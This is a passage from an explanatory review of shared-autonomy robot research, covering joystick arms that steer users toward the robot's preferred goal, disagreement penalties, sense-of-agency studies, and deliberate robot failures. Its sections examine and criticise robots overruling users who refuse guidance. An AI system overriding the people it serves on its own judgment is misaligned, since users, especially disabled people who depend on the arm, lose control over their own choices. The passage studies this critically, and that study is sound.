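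Thirty people made eight attempts each. In the first four, the blending weight λ was 0.5, so the misguided assistance supplied half of the command, and people succeeded 35% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. People who had struggled got a slower robot with λ = 0.2, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best performers got a faster robot with λ = 0.8 and still succeeded in 10 of 20. Everyone picked up a cup at least once, and success rates rose slightly with practice.

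Some participants moved the arm around first to find out how it responded. Others looked for a position above a cup where the arm would stay almost still, and only then started the descent. In a follow-up analysis without new participants, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, explained why such positions exist. In a simple version of hindsight optimization without obstacles, the robot moves towards an average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities:

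resting point = sum over all goals of p(goal) × position of that goal

Each joystick input changes the probabilities, which moves the resting point. Because the cups were inside the triangle, a skilled user could shift the resting point until it was above one of them, even though no cup was among the robot's possible goals. If the robot was outside the triangle, it would move back towards it whatever the user did.

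The same researchers also had 24 people play a computer game in which they popped moving bubbles. Players popped the most bubbles when the assistance fully controlled the movement and used key presses only as evidence of the player's goal. But ten of them described pressing keys more or less at random, and some just held one down. Such input may reveal little about what the user wants, which is a problem for any method that infers goals from it.

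The joystick robot in the 2017 experiment also inferred the person's goal from their input. Its model allows for accidental pushes in the wrong direction, but not for deliberate ones. Suppose a user who wants the left bottle briefly pushes right to see how the arm reacts. The robot could take this as evidence that they had switched goals, raise its estimate of how adaptable they are, and keep leading them to the right. No one seems to have tested how often this happens.

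Aronson and Short's tasks were simple, most of their participants were students, and people often watched others use the robot before their own turn. The arm experiment showed that people could work out how to overcome the assistance within a few minutes, but it had no condition without assistance, so we can't tell how much the assistance hindered them.

### Replications and disabled users

No one appears to have independently replicated the 2017 joystick experiment. The 60% in the later table-carrying study supports the earlier figure for that task, but the study came from the same line of research and used the same kind of online participants. In 2019, another group proposed adding mutual adaptation to a web page for controlling a robot, but only as an idea.

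Mutual adaptation also seems untested with disabled people, although Nikolaidis and colleagues developed it with them in mind. The researchers recruited their participants from the local community. Someone who depends on a robot arm every day might be more willing to accept its guidance, because steering is tiring, or less willing, because they have few other ways to act on their own choices.

Such tests are feasible, since researchers have studied other kinds of shared control with disabled users. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, ran 81 trials of an everyday task with 24 people who had limited use of their arms. In the multi-day study in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), practice alone made people much more efficient at plain teleoperation. By the last day, shared autonomy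 was faster and easier to use than teleoperation, with a similar workload. Its advantage was greatest when the robot travelled between rooms, while teleoperation sometimes did as well when the user could see the task up close.

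## When should a robot steer someone away from their own choice?

In a 2017 summary of his work, Nikolaidis distinguished two roles for a robot teammate. As an assistant, the robot works out what the person wants and maximises the person's reward. As an equal partner, it maximises its own reward, which may differ from the person's, and takes into account that its movements can change what the person does. He argued that advanced robots have information that people may lack, which they could use to guide people towards better ways of doing a task. He also suggested uses beyond robot arms, including a home robot that could "nudge" someone to take breaks and sleep more. The argument fits that example less well, since someone who stays up late may know as much about sleep as the robot does.

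Nikolaidis later told Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, that robots should "not just do the optimal thing but to adapt to our preferences". He was talking about a different project, described in *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (Dawson, 2023). A robot watches someone put together a small model aeroplane to predict how they will build something larger, so that it can fetch the right tool in advance. Its predictions were about 82% accurate.

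The remark is consistent with the earlier equal-partner argument, which is about cases where some methods give better results than others. Nikolaidis traced the project to a day in graduate school when he and a colleague assembled chairs in very different ways and both ended up with a chair. When every method works equally well, a robot has no reason to prefer another over the person's own.

Still, his later public remarks mostly describe robots as assistants. In *Humans and robots* (2022), a profile in his university's student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, he said that a robot has to adapt to its teammates' preferences and act in a way they find acceptable. He had also asked stroke patients what they would want a robot arm to do. One woman wanted help combing her hair, and his group built a system for it. The abstract of his talk at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), *Enhancing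 the Efficiency and Robustness of Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), describes robots that infer a teammate's preferences and offer help before the person asks.

### Mistaken, or just different?

The equal-partner argument works only if the robot is right about which goal is better, the user is mistaken rather than wanting something else, and the user can easily refuse.

The joystick model assumes the robot knows which bottle is better. Suppose the user sees that the cap on the right-hand bottle is loose and keeps pushing left. The user's pushing is useful information about the bottles, but the robot can interpret it only as a sign of low adaptability. The robot may give way, but it will try to lead the next user to the bottle with the loose cap.

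In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) contrast their model with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot has to learn the person's reward. In their model, the robot knows the true reward and the person learns it. This suits tasks with an agreed measure of success, but not tasks where success depends on what the person wants.

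A user who chooses an unstable grasp is making a mistake, because they want to lift the object and are about to drop it, but a user who wants water when the robot favours juice is not. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the person would change their mind if they knew what the robot knows. The joystick model cannot distinguish them, because both users push the joystick towards the bottle they chose. The 2017 experiment could not either, because the "optimal" bottle was just the one the participant had not picked.

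A robot can have better information than a person without having a different reward. In the game-theoretic model, the two share the same reward, and the person starts with false beliefs about it. This model fits Nikolaidis's argument better than his own definition of an equal partner does, because if the robot and the person really have different goals, the robot's extra knowledge does not explain why its goal should take priority.

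Refusing can also take effort, because the user has to keep pushing against the robot. In the simulations, even completely stubborn users sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle.

### The price of a refusal

In the joystick model, the robot incurs a penalty for overruling the user, and it overrules them whenever the better goal is worth more than that penalty. The model has no rule that gives the user the final say.

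With the experiment's numbers, four full disagreements outweigh the gain from reaching the optimal bottle. If that bottle were worth 15 points instead of 11, the gain would be 5 points. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, it would take sixteen full disagreements, at 0.32 points each, to outweigh that gain. The arm can reach a bottle in far fewer steps, so the robot would override even a user known to be fully stubborn.

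Designers could raise the penalty along with the reward. Multiplying the penalty by five, to 1.60, would roughly restore the original balance. But in this model the designer, not the user, still decides how many points a user's refusal is worth compared with a dropped bottle. To guarantee the user the final say, a designer would need a separate rule, such as one that makes the robot follow anyone who has insisted twice.

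The penalty is meant to reflect the risk that people will stop using the robot, but someone who cannot eat or drink without the arm may have to keep using it however often it overrules them. If the penalty were based only on that risk, the robot would be penalized least for overruling the people who depend on it most.

Carrying a table is different because the person can physically block the robot. In simulations for *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the better arrangement was worth 20 points and the other 15, and each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 10%. If the robot expects the person to hold out for three more steps, the better arrangement is worth only 20 × 0.9³ = 14.58 points, so it should give way at once. Unlike a joystick user, a person who never yields therefore has a veto, however many points the designer assigns to the better arrangement.

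### Trust and sense of agency

People may care about control even when they trust the robot. The trust ratings in the 2017 joystick experiment were about the robot, for instance whether it would do the right thing at the right time. They didn't measure sense of agency, which is a person's experience of causing and controlling what happens, so the high ratings for mutual adaptation don't show that people felt in control. A passenger can trust a taxi driver without feeling that they are driving. The questionnaire statement closest to sense of agency was "The robot was responsive to me," but Nikolaidis and colleagues combined it with four others into a single score for collaboration.

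Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured agency directly. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can, with the blending weight λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants then rated four statements, including whether they felt they were controlling the arm and whether it had moved as they intended. All four scores fell as λ rose, even though the robot was heading for the correct can throughout. The study did not test a robot that steers toward a different object, which would probably reduce the sense of agency further.

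People also reported more agency when the gripper took a longer path (r = 0.52), which suggests a trade-off between control and efficiency. But λ affects both agency and path length, since a robot with more control steers straighter and leaves the user less to do. The correlation therefore does not show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. The analysis also treats 120 ratings from 24 people as independent, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

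Despite this trade-off, some attempts with a high λ produced a path close to the shortest possible while the average agency score stayed above 3, the neutral point on the five-point scale. Collier and colleagues conclude that designers could choose a level of assistance that preserves agency with little loss of performance. However, they did not identify what distinguished those attempts from the others.

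In a second part of the study, participants could set λ themselves with a dial. The average setting was around 0.5 in 54% of attempts, around 1 in 20% and 0 in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 and participants did not move it during two thirds of the attempts, so many may have accepted the default rather than chosen to share control.

The researchers also propose monitoring agency during a task by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores. A robot could calculate the angle continuously, so it might help designers set a disagreement penalty that reflects lost control as well as lost trust.

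The participants came from a university's research pool, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

### Who controls the robot, and how much is at stake

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people about four kinds of household robot. Participants watched a video of a robot doing chores, read a description of each kind, and rated how much agency they would feel. A statistical model fitted to the answers gave these predictions on a five-point scale, for users who had not said that they trusted the third party:

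| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired operator controls it remotely | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues found that involving a third party reduced people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. In the 2017 joystick model, the designer is such a third party because they decide which bottle is better. Letting users set the rewards, or at least the disagreement penalty, might therefore preserve more of their sense of agency. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and none of their four robots used shared autonomy.

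The participants also ranked the robots for tasks with different risks. For watering plants or fetching the mail, they mostly preferred a robot that acted by itself. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly put the robot they controlled first and the fully autonomous one last. This poses a difficulty for the equal-partner argument, because a robot's better information could help most when a mistake would be dangerous, and those are the tasks people least want to hand over.

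Their preference does not prove that they would make better decisions than the robot, and some participants doubted their own ability to steer it. They were also responding to descriptions rather than using a robot, and all were between 18 and 34. But the survey suggests designers cannot assume people will accept more guidance as the stakes rise. Yang and colleagues warn of "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for someone's supposed benefit without the person knowing or accepting its aim.

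### Telling people what the robot knows

If a user is mistaken because they lack information, the robot could provide it and let them decide. Nikolaidis's work on speaking robots comes close to this. In the table-carrying experiment described earlier, everyone switched to the robot's arrangement when it could give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise," but only 79% did when it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

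The researchers suspected that "I think" made the robot sound unsure, so they tested "I know the best way of doing the task" on another 52 people. 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust ratings were similar. Several people still didn't believe the robot, and one wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it."

The researchers describe the commands as telling people how to act and the claims as telling them why. But the claim "I know the best way" gives no reason that anyone could check. The real reason was the robot's view of the door. Some people who heard the commands worked this out, and one wrote that the robot "wanted to see the doorway." The researchers suggest having the robot explain that it cannot see the door, but leave this for later work. The experiment therefore compared two ways of persuading people without giving them the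 facts they needed to judge the robot's choice.

### Failing on purpose

A robot can also show people its limits. In the game-theoretic study, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 60 people clear a table with a robot three times. The person could put cups in a blue bin, move the bins or empty the water bottles, while the robot picked up bottles. Participants did not know that the robot might knock the blue bin off the table, or that the farther bottle was too heavy for it when full. The team scored a point for each object that ended up in a bin:

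| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed that a person who saw an action go wrong would learn the right response to it with probability 0.9. In the main version of the experiment, the robot using this model tried both bottles in the first round, even though the model predicted that this would probably fail. The expected score over three rounds is 0 + 3.60 + 3.96 = 7.56 points, compared with 6.78 for picking up only the near bottle each time.

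The comparison robot assumed that seeing any one action would teach people the right response to every action. It therefore started with the near bottle, which was sure to earn a point, and tried both bottles in the second round. But watching the bin fall had taught people nothing about the heavy bottle, and six of the ten participants in that group did not empty that bottle in time. The robot that failed early scored 42% more on average. In another version, the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time, and the advantage was 52%.

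This fits the equal-partner argument better than the joystick experiment does. Everyone had been told to put as many objects as possible in the bins, so a person who left the bottle full was mistaken by their own standard. After the failure, they could make a better-informed choice, and the robot did not have to overrule them.

A robot should fail on purpose only when the failure is safe and has minor consequences. It should not drop someone's medication to demonstrate its limits. The experimenter also told participants that the motors had exceeded their limits and briefly explained what that meant, so the demonstration was not wholly self-explanatory. The study did not include a robot that simply said the full bottle was too heavy, which might have worked as well without wasting a round.

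### Signalling through the arm's movement

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, built a robot arm that signals its intentions through how readily it moves. The system infers the user's goal and blends their command with its own, as in ordinary shared autonomy. It then adds a force that depends on the angle between the user's input and the robot's intended direction. When the robot is unsure of the goal, this force is a resistance:

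resistance = base level − strength × cos(angle)

The base level of resistance was 2 in the experiment, and the strength of the steering rises with the robot's confidence. At a strength of 1, the resistance is 1 in the robot's preferred direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction, so the arm feels sluggish when the user disagrees with the robot and responsive when they agree. Once the robot's confidence passes a threshold, the force changes sign and drives the arm along instead of resisting it, most strongly when the user is already pushing the robot's way.

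Twelve people used the system to pick up stationery, sometimes switching goals midway or going back and forth between them. They finished faster than with plain teleoperation or ordinary shared autonomy, and their commands agreed more with the robot's. Ordinary shared autonomy did not reduce disagreement compared with teleoperation, and increased it when people kept changing their minds. Ten of the twelve preferred the new system, although nine had a background in robotics.

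The guidance field both informs and steers people, so the experiment can't show which effect helped. Closer agreement could mean that people understood the robot better, or that they stopped pushing in directions the arm resisted. The difference matters less in this system because the robot is meant to help with the user's own goal. If a designer used the same field to lead people to the robot's preferred goal, they would meet extra resistance whenever they refused, and making the signal clearer would also make refusing harder.

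### Steering people towards practice

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, steer people for a different reason, to stop them losing skill when a machine helps them. Their method looks for situations in which the user has the most to learn. It estimates how well the user would do from a given position with and without help:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

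Help makes little difference if the user can already manage alone, or if the situation is too hard even with help. The system plans several routes and chooses the one with the best combination of learnability and task performance. It also reduces its help where there is more to learn. With a blending weight of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

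The researchers tested the method on 60 people in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parallel parking. Participants first drove without help, then practised with the new method, with ordinary blending or alone, and finally drove without help again. In racing, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blending. In parking, the advantage was more than sevenfold when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. These ratios are imprecise because each group had only ten people. People using the method also had far fewer collisions during practice than those who practised alone, about half as many in racing.

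Practising alone improved lap times more than this method did, and blending led to fewer collisions during parking practice. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study does not show whether people kept their new skills.

Proximal State Nudging keeps the user's goal but changes the route, sometimes towards a harder stretch than the user would have chosen. Some drivers would welcome this, but others may just want to park. For users of robot arms, the case for it depends on whether they can improve and want to. In the multi-day study described earlier, people with quadriplegia became much more efficient at teleoperation with practice, so some of them might benefit from help that lets them learn. Srivastava and colleagues mention robot arms as a possible use, but they tested people only on driving.
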